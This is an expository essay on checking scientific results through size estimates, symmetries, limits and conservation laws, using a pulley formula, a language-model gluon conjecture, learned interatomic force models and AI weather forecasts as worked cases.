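People estimate familiar things fairly well, at least as a group. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked people how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters would fit into containers such as a measuring cup, and measured the true numbers by hand. The median guess was off by 57% on average, which is good enough to catch a tenfold error. A single person's guess would usually be further off. Seven of the ten language models tested did worse than the human median, even taking the median of 30 answers from each,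 but the newest of them date from 2024.

Researchers often test models on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 such questions to 15 models that anyone can download. Depending on the model, only 12 to 34% of the answers were within a factor of about three of the reference answer, and 30 to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Checking results against estimates this poor would lead to rejecting a large share of correct results.

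Asking the same model many times hardly helped. The average of 30 answers had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single answer, because a model tends to repeat its mistake on a given question. If a share ρ of the variation in error is common to all of a model's answers to a question, then N answers are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ was about 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

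Larger models seem to do better. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) gives results for an unnamed frontier model on all 557 questions in the set from which Fortuna and Bertalanič took theirs. An exact answer scores 1, and each tenfold error lowers the score by a third of a point. The median score was 0.737, so the typical answer was off by a factor of about six. The average score was 0.391 for quantities below 1. Some of these errors may be in the answer key, since Sentinel reports finding wrong reference answers, and Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of theirs as possible mistakes.

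Models also underestimate how far off their estimates might be. Epstein and colleagues asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges that would contain the true answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. A check that rejected everything outside such a range would reject about 35% of correct answers. Asking for more certainty didn't help much. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%.

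The researchers corrected this by measuring how far the true answers fell outside the model's ranges on questions whose answers they knew. They then widened all its later ranges by enough to have covered 99% of those answers. On new questions, the widened ranges covered close to 99% of the true answers. A human checker can similarly estimate a few dozen known quantities of the same kind and use the errors to choose the failure gap.

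## Checking symmetries and known limits

Symmetries and known limits can catch errors too small for a size check because they require exact agreement.

### Symmetry tests

A checker can test a symmetry by changing the inputs in a way that has a known effect on the answer, then comparing the two answers. In the pulley problem, either weight can be called m1, so swapping the weights must reverse the sign of the acceleration without changing its size. With weights of 3 and 2 kg, the correct formula gives 1.635 m/s² before the swap and −1.635 m/s² after it. Version D gives 1.23 and then −1.09, so a checker can tell it is wrong without knowing the correct acceleration.

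Whether version D passes the swap check depends on the weights chosen. If they are equal, D gives 0 before and after the swap, so it passes. Versions A, B and C pass with any weights because their mistakes concern the pulley, which the swap doesn't change.

Software testers use the same idea when they have no correct answer to compare with, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. The 2018 review *Testing Scientific Software* notes that scientific programs often have this problem. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed rerunning such a program on a changed input and checking that the two outputs are related as they should be.

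One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A faulty program may well fail this test, because it explores the network in a different order when searching from y to x and is likely to make a different mistake. Another example is a program that solves a set of linear equations. Reordering the equations must not change the solution, but it may change which number the program divides by at each step, and so expose a bug in how it chooses that number.

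A symmetry check that compares two runs can miss a mistake that both runs make, because their outputs can still agree. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) therefore proposes judging a test by how much code only one of the two runs uses.

The relation also has to be true of the problem. As Chen and his co-authors point out, the route test doesn't work on a network with one-way streets. The swap test wouldn't work on a pulley with a ratchet that lets it turn only one way. Finding good relations takes knowledge of the subject, and *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) describes the search as labour-intensive, slow and expensive. Once somebody has written a relation down, a program can check results against it.

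### Limit tests

Testing a formula's limits means sending each quantity in turn to zero, to infinity or to equality with another quantity of the same kind, and comparing the result with the right answer wherever that is already known.

If m1 = m2, the weights balance, so a must be 0. With I = 0, the formula must become the textbook one for a massless pulley, (m1 − m2)g/(m1 + m2). As I grows very large, the weights can hardly turn the pulley, so a must shrink towards 0 without changing sign. The same must happen if R shrinks while I stays fixed, as when the string runs over a thin axle attached to a heavy flywheel, because the string then has almost no leverage.

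| Test | Right answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the weights | the sign reverses | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Equal weights | 0 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| I = 0 | 1.962 m/s² | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| I grows without limit | shrinks to 0, same sign | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| R shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0, same sign | fails | fails | passes | passes |

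Version D gives 1.401 m/s² when I = 0. Version A, which had already failed the dimension check, contains no R, so it gives 1.958 m/s² no matter how thin the axle is.

Version B shows why a checker should test values on the way to a limit as well as extreme ones. Its denominator is 5 kg minus the pulley's term, I/R². As this term rises towards 5 kg, the acceleration grows without bound. Beyond 5 kg, the heavier weight accelerates upward, at 9.81 m/s² when the term is 6 kg. A checker who tries only 1,000 kg gets −0.0099 m/s², and will pass the formula if they round that to zero and ignore the minus sign.

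Version C passes every test in the table because it halves the pulley's term, and halving doesn't change a term that is zero or make a very large one small. A checker can catch the error by testing how fast the acceleration shrinks as the pulley gets heavier. When the weights barely accelerate, the string tensions are almost exactly m1g and m2g. The torque on the pulley is then about (m1 − m2)gR, and dividing by I and multiplying by R gives a ≈ (m1 − m2)gR²/I. For a pulley term of 1,000 kg, this is 0.0098 m/s². The correct formula also gives 0.0098, but C gives 0.0194. This test needs a short derivation of its own, though, and a checker who repeats C's mistake there will pass C again.

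### The gluon formula

The formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured for gluons had to meet much stricter conditions than a pulley formula. It covers the case in which one minus-helicity gluon decays into any number of plus-helicity gluons, all with specially aligned momenta. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, n. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, notes in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) that the physicists had chosen the problem and the special alignment, which earlier work had pointed to.

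Once some standard factors are set aside, the formula is a product of n − 2 factors:

A = ½(s₂,₃ + s₁,₂) × ½(s₃,₄ + s₁,₂₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁,ₙ + s₁,₂…ₙ₋₁)

Each s is +1 or −1. If we draw the remaining part of each gluon's momentum as an arrow in a plane, s shows which side of one arrow another lies on. For example, s₁,₂₃ compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 and 3. Each factor is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole amplitude.

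The physicists' step-by-step check used the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. It splits the ordered list of gluons into consecutive groups, multiplies the values already found for the groups by a factor for the way they join, and sums the results over all possible splits. The check is a strong test because it amounts to the full calculation and doesn't depend on the pattern the model found. Guevara and colleagues checked the formula algebraically for every n. Agreement in a few cases would mean little, since a formula that can only give 1, 0 or −1 will often be right by luck.

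The other main test was the limit in which one gluon's energy goes to zero. By Weinberg's soft theorem, the amplitude then approaches the smaller amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a factor that depends only on that gluon's two neighbours in the list. For gluon n, the factor is ½(sₙ₋₁,ₙ + sₙ,₁).

The formula's last factor contains s₁,₂…ₙ₋₁ instead of sₙ,₁, but the two are equal. Momentum conservation makes all the arrows add up to zero, so the sum of arrows 2 to n − 1 is minus the sum of arrows 1 and n. Comparing arrow 1 with that sum gives the same sign as comparing arrow n with arrow 1. So the last factor is what the theorem requires, and the other factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons. Guevara and colleagues report that the theorem also holds for every other gluon except the minus gluon, though this takes more work to show.

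The soft theorem is a much stronger check than the limits in the pulley problem because it links every amplitude to a smaller one. But it would miss an error that doubled the formula for every n, because both sides of the theorem would double. The paper's other listed conditions, such as the rule that reversing the list changes at most the sign, would miss it too, since they only compare amplitudes with each other or require a sum of them to be zero. Only a case with a known value, such as three gluons, or the recursion, which starts from fixed values, would reveal the error.

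According to OpenAI, a version of GPT-5.2 set up for long reasoning then worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The proof shows that in this kind of decay, one of the two joining factors in the recursion is always zero for a group of two or more outgoing gluons. So only the split that leaves each gluon on its own contributes, and rewriting that term with plus and minus signs gives the formula.

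The proof showed that the pattern continues beyond six gluons. Some patterns fail after the first few cases. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six.

Sometimes enough conditions together amount to a proof. In *Gluons and Knots*, Guevara (2026) draws the gluons' arrows end to end as a closed polygon. The amplitude stays constant as the polygon changes shape, except at certain moments, such as when a corner crosses an edge, and a rule gives the size of each jump. Guevara argues that only one function obeys these rules, satisfies the soft theorem and the reversal rule, and has the right value for a triangle (the three-gluon case). This fixes the amplitude for every polygon except borderline shapes.

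He used this to justify a new formula that expresses the amplitude in terms of knots. An automated research system had proposed its general form, but that version was wrong and he had to correct it. For certain star-shaped polygons, he also calculated the amplitude directly and found, apart from the sign, the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on, which are familiar from counting problems. Combined with earlier results on knots, the formula gives the same numbers.

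In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) did a related calculation for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in two ways. They first started from the three-graviton amplitude and added gravitons one at a time using a family of soft theorems, assuming that the theorems apply here and that the amplitude doesn't jump within the region they studied. They then solved the graviton version of the recursion and got the same formula. They don't know whether the first method would work outside that region.

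### Limits and symmetries that mislead

Some limits depend on the order in which a checker takes them. Suppose the pulley problem has only one weight, so m2 = 0 and a = m1g/(m1 + I/R²). The acceleration becomes g if the pulley's moment of inertia I goes to zero first, but 0 if m1 does. When both go to zero together, there is no single limit, because the result depends on the ratio of m1 to I/R². A checker who expects a weightless system to fall at g could reject the correct formula.

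Other limits are singular, which means that making a quantity smaller and smaller gives a different result from setting it to zero. In 1752 the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert showed that a fluid with no viscosity would exert no drag on a body moving steadily through it. But the drag on a ball doesn't shrink to zero as the viscosity does. The usual formula for air drag on a ball doesn't include viscosity, so a checker who required zero drag at zero viscosity would wrongly reject it.

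The presumed zero for single-minus gluon amplitudes can mislead a checker in a similar way. These amplitudes can be nonzero, but only when the momenta are exactly in a special alignment. Someone who tested momenta closer and closer to that alignment would find zero every time. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) goes through the usual argument for zero and mentions the exception in a footnote.

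A symmetry can also turn out not to hold in nature. Until 1956, most physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible, a principle called parity conservation. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli, a founder of quantum mechanics, said he was ready to bet that the symmetry would hold.

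Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested mirror symmetry with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits electrons. They cooled it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei vertically. An upright mirror beside the sample would reverse the direction of spin but leave up and down unchanged. If the mirror image were equally possible, as many electrons would come out along the spin as against it. Wu's group found that more came out against it, and published the result in early 1957. Before then, a checker who required every theory to be mirror-symmetric would have rejected the correct theory of this decay.

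Swapping m1 and m2 in the pulley problem is a safer check than mirror symmetry because it only relabels the weights. Whether mirror symmetry holds is a physical question that needs evidence for each force. As far as anyone has found, it holds for gravity and electromagnetism, so a formula in those fields that broke it would be suspect.

### Choosing an informative limit

The hardest step is choosing a limit where the right answer is known and likely mistakes would give a different one, so a checker needs some idea of what those mistakes are. In the pulley problem, the most obvious case is equal weights, but all four faulty versions pass because each has the correct numerator.

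A likely mistake for a language model is to give a familiar result instead of the one the question calls for. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) lists this among the errors that strong models still make. In the pulley problem, the familiar result is the formula for a massless pulley. It passes the checks that swap the weights, make them equal, or set I = 0, where the formula is exact. But for a pulley term of 1,000 kg it gives 1.962 m/s², about 200 times too much. A checker who expects this mistake should test the heavy pulley first.

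Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested whether models misuse standard formulas, using 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science. They wrote pairs of problems that differed in one sentence, and the change made the standard formula invalid. Across 16 set-ups of models that anyone can download, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the changed problems. Depending on the set-up, 32 to 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the standard formula's result.

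One of their pairs concerns the warming effect of carbon dioxide, measured in watts per square metre. For small increases, the effect is nearly proportional to the increase. For larger ones, the better formula is 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. If the concentration rises by 1%, the proportional rule gives 0.0535 and the logarithm 0.0532, so a test with a small increase would pass both. If the concentration doubles, the proportional rule gives 5.35 and the logarithm 3.71. A test at zero carbon dioxide would wrongly reject the logarithmic formula, which goes to minus infinity there but is only meant for concentrations not too far from today's.

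Asking a model whether the standard formula applied didn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models tested, answered no for 32% of the changed problems and 6% of the unchanged ones. When it answered no and then got the problem wrong, 53% of its answers still matched the standard formula's value. The newest models do better. On 46 problems of this type, frontier models that reasoned before answering got 97 to 99% right, while GPT-5.5 without reasoning got 78%.

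Checking only the direction of an effect is especially weak. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of an invented physics and asked how much certain quantities would change. None of the 60 predictions got the direction wrong, but 23 gave a ratio that follows only from ordinary physics. A direction check would have passed all 23, while working out one simple ratio from the invented rules would have caught them.

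## Checking conservation laws

A conservation check adds up a quantity such as energy or mass at two moments and tests whether the change matches what flowed in or out. It rules out version C of the pulley formula, which halves the pulley's term but passed the checks on units, size, symmetry and simple limits.

The checker first lists everything that counts towards the total, then every way the total can increase or decrease. The residual is the change in the total minus the net flow in.

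For the pulley, the conserved quantity is energy. If the weights start from rest and the 3 kg weight drops 1 m while the 2 kg weight rises 1 m, the falling weight loses 29.43 J of potential energy and the rising one gains 19.62 J. Without friction, the remaining 9.81 J must all become kinetic energy. The weights and the rim of the pulley move at the same speed v, so the kinetic energy is ½(m1 + m2 + I/R²)v², where the sum in brackets is 6 kg. A constant acceleration a over a distance h gives v² = 2ah, so after 1 m the kinetic energy in joules is 6 times the acceleration in m/s².

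| Version | a | Energy of motion after 1 m | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.635 m/s² | 9.81 J | 0 |
| A | 1.958 m/s² | 11.75 J | +1.94 J |
| B | 2.453 m/s² | 14.72 J | +4.91 J |
| C | 1.784 m/s² | 10.70 J | +0.89 J |
| D | 1.226 m/s² | 7.36 J | −2.45 J |

All four faulty versions fail. Rounding the acceleration to three decimals changes the energy by at most 0.003 J, so it can't explain C's surplus of 0.89 J.

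The check is this strong because it nearly solves the problem. Setting the energy released, (m1 − m2)gh, equal to the energy of motion, (m1 + m2 + I/R²)ah, and cancelling h gives the correct formula. This is shorter than the original derivation because it doesn't involve the string tensions. But as with the heavy-pulley test, a checker who repeats C's mistake will pass C. That checker would put 5.5 kg in the bracket, and the correct formula would then seem to give only 8.99 J.

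The sign of the residual also matters. In a real machine, friction in the axle turns some of the energy into heat, which might explain a shortfall like D's but not a surplus like C's.

### Setting the tolerance

A simulation can fail an energy balance even when it uses the right equation. For a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, the simplest method moves the weight at its current speed for one time step and changes the speed according to the spring's pull at the start of the step. With 100 steps per bounce, this method raises the energy by 48% in a single bounce. The Verlet method, common in simulations of atoms, orders the updates differently. With the same step, the energy varies but stays within a band 0.1% wide.

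Halving the step size is one way to test whether it causes the residual. In the Verlet simulation, this shrinks the band to a quarter of its width. A residual that stays the same with shorter steps has another cause.

The shape of the residual over time also helps identify its cause. *EquiFiLM* (2026) describes a learned model of the forces between atoms and tests its energy conservation over 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The total energy fluctuated within a band of about 0.18 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, which the paper attributes to the length of the time step. The average drifted by no more than 0.010 meV per atom. Faulty forces would have made the energy drift steadily. A run this short could still miss a very slow drift.

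### Forces that don't come from an energy

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating this many thousands of times. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces but takes a lot of computing, so researchers train models to predict them. Many of these models predict the energy of the whole arrangement of atoms and calculate the force on each atom from how steeply the energy changes as that atom moves. Such forces are conservative, which *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) defines as doing no net work on any path that ends where it began.

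Other models predict the forces directly, which takes two to three times less compute according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). But these forces aren't constrained to be the gradient of an energy, so atoms that return to their starting positions may have gained energy, violating conservation.

In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained both kinds of model on liquid water and simulated it with no heat flowing in or out. With conservative forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With direct forces, the water warmed by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and useful simulations often last hundreds of picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose model with direct forces that was not trained on this water data, heated the water about ten times faster.

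The average force error, the usual measure of accuracy, is a poor indicator of this. The direct model's error was about 30% larger than the conservative model's, but *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* notes that direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks.

A checker can find forces that don't conserve energy without running a long simulation. The checker nudges one atom, records how the force on a second atom changes, then does the reverse. If the forces come from an energy, the two responses are equal. Bigi and colleagues turned the mismatch into a score from 0, for fully conservative forces, to 1. Their direct water model scored 0.004 and ORB scored 0.015. Even these small mismatches caused large heating because energy kept building up.

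In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) ran 64 models through 14 tests that need no reference quantum calculations. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, although all the models have small reported errors on standard test data. Models that predict forces directly, rather than deriving them from an energy, scored at most 0.21 out of 1 on each of four tests of whether forces and stresses are consistent with an energy.

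The same models did much better, scoring 0.70 or more, on a test that runs a simulation forward, reverses every velocity and runs it again to see whether the atoms return to their starting positions. The Verlet method passes this test with any force that depends only on the atoms' positions, even if the force doesn't conserve energy. *MLIP Arena* (2025) compares the force between two atoms with the slope of the energy as they move apart. This can catch direct forces, but Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that it misses any mismatch perpendicular to the line between the atoms.

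To learn how small a residual they could expect, Hänseroth and Dreßler ran the tests on a simple textbook formula for the forces between atoms, which conserves energy exactly. On the tests that don't depend on averages over a simulation, its residuals were between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Many of the learned models use fewer digits than the calculation with this formula did. The median overall score was 0.71 for those models and 0.91 for the ones that can use more digits, and rounding probably explains some of that gap. All the models that can use more digits come from two families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of precision from that of design.

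Simulations of atoms often use a thermostat, a routine that speeds atoms up or slows them down to hold the temperature steady. The thermostat adds and removes energy, so the energy balance has to include that heat. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) warns against judging such runs by energy conservation alone.

A thermostat can also hide the fault. When Bigi and colleagues used one that adjusts all the atoms together, the average temperature of ORB's water stayed within 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A strong thermostat that adjusts each atom separately brought both close to the target but slowed the water's diffusion about fivefold. Bigi and colleagues prefer to use direct forces for most steps and correct them with conservative forces every eighth step.

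Drift can have other causes. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports drift even in a model whose forces are derived from an energy. In that model each atom interacts with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so the energy can jump when one neighbour replaces another. A version in which neighbours enter and leave smoothly did conserve energy. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), a model that had not finished training drifted over 100 times more than the finished version of the same design. So an energy balance can show that something is wrong with a force model, but further tests are needed to find the cause.

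### Right energy, wrong motion

A simulation can conserve energy exactly and still get the motion wrong. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. In suitable units, a graph of the weight's velocity against its position is a circle whose size depends only on the energy. A simulation that runs 1% fast traces the same circle, so its energy is always right. But after 50 true bounces it has completed 50.5, so the weight is at the top when it should be at the bottom.

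Testing each step against the equation of motion reveals the fault at once. Over one step, the weight should move by its average speed multiplied by the step's duration, but here it moves 1% further. The steps must be short because the test estimates the average speed from the speeds at the start and end of each step. With 100 steps per bounce, this estimate causes an error of only 0.03%, but with 20 steps the error is 0.8%, which could easily hide the fault.

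The energy check would catch the error if the checker calculated the speeds from successive positions instead of taking them from the program. The energy would then rise and fall by 2% during each bounce.

Lassen and colleagues argue from this that, in general, many different rules of motion can satisfy the same list of conservation laws, though only one of those rules is true. Adding another law may rule some of them out, but the rest aren't guaranteed to be close to the truth. If a system has n variables, even n − 1 independent conserved quantities fix only the path it follows, and its speed along that path can still be wrong. A complete list of physical laws would settle the motion, but in practice checkers can test only a few of them.

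They then rank the tests by which errors they can catch.

| Test | What the checker compares | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved total | the total at two moments | the right path at the wrong speed |
| Budget | the change in a quantity and the flows that should cause it | errors that cancel out over the interval or region |
| Equation of motion | the rate of change at each moment and the rate the equation gives | errors in situations that the simulation never reached |

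A budget covers quantities that change, such as the heat in one part of an ocean. The oscillator's position also changes, and its budget reveals the error in the fast simulation because the position changes more than the recorded speeds allow. But a budget for the water in a region would not detect water that moved to the wrong place inside it. A simulation that satisfies the equation of motion at every point along its path will also satisfy every budget and conserve every total that it should.

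Tests of a single feature of the motion, such as the time each bounce takes, don't fit neatly into this ranking. An oscillator that slowly loses energy can still have the correct period, so it passes a timing test but fails the energy balance, while the fast oscillator does the opposite.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the model moves continuously between its outputs. That assumption is reasonable for short steps but may not hold for the long steps, typically six hours, that learned weather models often take. It is also difficult to check every step of those models against the full equations of the atmosphere.

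### Mass, water and energy in weather forecasts

In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) set out nine tests for weather models, three of which concern conservation. They compared ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a simulation.

The forecasts came from five systems. Pangu-Weather (Huawei), GraphCast (Google DeepMind) and FuXi are learned models. NeuralGCM solves equations for the large-scale flow and learns the rest, and HRES is ECMWF's conventional forecast. The conservation tests excluded FuXi because its data lacked humidity.

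For each forecast, the researchers calculated the total mass of dry air in the atmosphere, which should stay constant, and fitted a straight line to its changes. Water and energy constantly enter and leave the atmosphere, so for those they subtracted the trend in ERA5. These are the average drifts over ten days, in percent per day.

| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 |
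| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 |

Pangu-Weather loses nearly 3% of the atmosphere's water vapour in ten days relative to ERA5. It also loses 0.0175% of the atmosphere's energy a day, which looks negligible only because the total is so large. By rough arithmetic, the atmosphere holds 2.6 billion joules above each square metre of ground, so the loss is about 5 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Over ten days, the energy loss would cool the atmosphere by roughly half a degree, which is tolerable in a weather forecast but would ruin a climate simulation. A checker should therefore compare a conservation error with the flows that matter for the intended use, as well as with the total.

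Some of these figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. NeuralGCM's calculation used surface pressure from ERA5, and surface pressure largely determines the mass of dry air, so its good result there mostly reflects ERA5. ERA5 itself doesn't conserve water or energy exactly, because its makers keep correcting it towards observations. Kasteleyn and colleagues couldn't test a proper water budget because rain and evaporation weren't available for every model, so a model that overestimated both by the same amount would pass.

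The total energy in HRES, which solves the equations of the atmosphere, drifted more than in GraphCast. But GraphCast, like many learned models, smooths its forecasts, because a storm forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the storm was and one where it was forecast. Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the scale at which a forecast keeps less than half of ERA5's wind energy. It grew from 320 km after 12 hours to 1,127 km after ten days for GraphCast, but stayed at about 112 km for HRES. Wind makes up well under 1% of the atmosphere's energy, so GraphCast could lose much of its small-scale wind with little change in the total.

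FuXi had the opposite fault by day ten, with too much wind energy at small scales. The other tests also showed its wind and pressure becoming less consistent with each other. Away from the equator, the pressure pattern nearly determines large-scale winds. The mismatch between the two in FuXi's forecasts exceeded that in ERA5 by 4.9 m/s after 12 hours and by 28.8 m/s after ten days.

Kasteleyn and colleagues don't aim for a residual of zero when a balance holds only approximately. For example, pressure and gravity nearly balance in the vertical direction, and the learned models came closer to that balance than ERA5 did. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret this as another sign of smoothing. It may be, but they also say that most of ERA5's imbalance comes from how it was processed, so the smaller residuals could partly mean that the models hadn't copied those flaws.

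### How the weather develops

Lassen and colleagues tested how well Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third learned model, FengWu, reproduce changes in an index of how strongly the air circulates around the Arctic at heights of about 16 to 20 km. They found 772 moments in 46 winters when the index was close to normal, and searched ERA5 for earlier conditions, such as waves rising from below, that indicated where it would go next. From more than 4.3 million combinations of conditions, they kept 672 whose link to the index held across different winters. Each combination picks out a group of starting dates, and they ran the models from those dates to see whether the index changed as it had in ERA5.

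FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind throughout the forecast. But Pangu-Weather followed the index best over days six to ten, with an average error of 0.09 standard deviations, against 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast. On dates when ERA5's index fell sharply, the errors were 0.15 for Pangu-Weather, 0.27 for GraphCast and 0.33 for FengWu.

Lassen and colleagues didn't run conservation tests on these forecasts. In the results of Kasteleyn and colleagues, Pangu-Weather lost more energy and had a larger water drift than GraphCast, yet it followed the circulation better in Lassen's forecasts. A comparison of two models on different dates is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that conservation is separate from correct motion.

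Model errors may not explain all of the mismatch with ERA5. Some of the earlier conditions cover up to 30 days, but the models start from only the latest one or two states, so they may lack information that the index depends on.

In the atmosphere, wind energy also passes, on balance, from small features to large ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this in four models that produce many possible forecasts from one start: NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, a version of ECMWF's learned model. They compared 50 five-day forecasts from each model, starting on 26 June 2021, with ECMWF's conventional set of 50.

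FourCastNet 3, GenCast and AIFS-ENS had realistic amounts of wind energy at every scale. But small-scale energy rose over time in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and changed little in FourCastNet 3, whereas it fell in the conventional forecasts. It also fell in NeuralGCM-ENS, as it should, but that model had too little small-scale energy to begin with. The first three models would therefore do better than NeuralGCM-ENS on a test of the amounts, but worse on a test of how the amounts change.

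These results come from a single starting date. The conventional forecasts also began with added small-scale noise, while the learned models began from ERA5, so some of the difference may come from the starting data. A change in energy at one scale doesn't prove that the energy moved to another, because storms add energy and friction removes it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences between forecasts grow fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones. At scales of about 4,000 km and above, the differences grew realistically in all four models. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the conventional forecasts' spread and didn't catch up. The other three began with about as much spread as the conventional forecasts, whose spread was already at its maximum, so the test couldn't show whether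 these models reproduce the fast early growth. The paper's conclusion that learned models have difficulty reproducing this growth rests mainly on NeuralGCM-ENS and on earlier studies.

### Beta decay and the missing energy

Sometimes a balance fails because the checker's list of flows is incomplete. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into a nucleus of another element. Each nucleus of a given kind releases the same amount of energy, so if only the electron left, every electron should carry nearly the same energy. In 1914 the British physicist James Chadwick found that the electrons had a continuous range of energies up to a maximum.

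One explanation was that all the electrons started with the maximum energy and some lost part of it on the way out of the sample. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by putting a radioactive sample, now known as bismuth-210, in a calorimeter, which measures heat. Its walls stopped the electrons and should also have collected any energy they had lost on the way. If the explanation was right, the heat would come to about 1.05 million electronvolts per decay, the maximum. They measured about 0.35 million, so two-thirds of the energy was missing.

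Niels Bohr was ready to accept that energy is conserved only on average in beta decay. In December 1930 Pauli suggested instead that a light, neutral particle carries off the missing energy and escapes through the walls of the apparatus. Anyone can make the energy balance by assuming an unseen particle with the right amount of energy, but this one, later named the neutrino, also balanced the spin, which is conserved too. The electron carries half a unit of spin, while the spin of the nucleus can change only by whole units, so a second particle with half a unit balances the total.

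Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay used the neutrino to predict how the electrons' energies should be distributed below the maximum. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

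## Results from models built or trained to pass the check

Pauli assumed that the neutrino carried exactly the energy needed to make beta decay balance, so the balance could not test whether the neutrino existed. Similarly, a plausibility check does not independently test the results of a model that was built or trained to pass it.

A check is informative only if some wrong results fail it. When a model's design, training or correction step makes every output meet a condition, that condition is an enforced constraint, and checking it catches no wrong outputs. For example, ECMWF's rain layer made the check for negative rain uninformative.

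### How an output comes to pass

Designers can build a condition into the model. Version D of the pulley formula fails the swap test, giving 1.226 m/s² before the swap and −1.090 m/s² after it. A programmer could run D in both orders and return half the difference, which would give 1.158 and −1.158 m/s² and make the formula pass the swap test with any weights. The correct values are 1.635 and −1.635 m/s², so this change makes the first answer worse and the second better, but both are still wrong. Setting I to 0 reveals the fault, because the formula then gives 1.314 instead of 1.962 m/s².

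Neural networks with a built-in symmetry have the same limitation. Lassen and colleagues point out that such a network cannot make errors that break the symmetry, but it can still make any error that respects it. They also discuss Hamiltonian networks, which learn an energy function and calculate the motion from it. These networks conserve the energy they have learned, which may differ from the true energy. If one learns a spring that is 2% too stiff, the energy stays constant when calculated with the network's stiffness, but rises and falls by 2% when calculated with the true stiffness. The check still works if the checker uses an independent formula for the energy.

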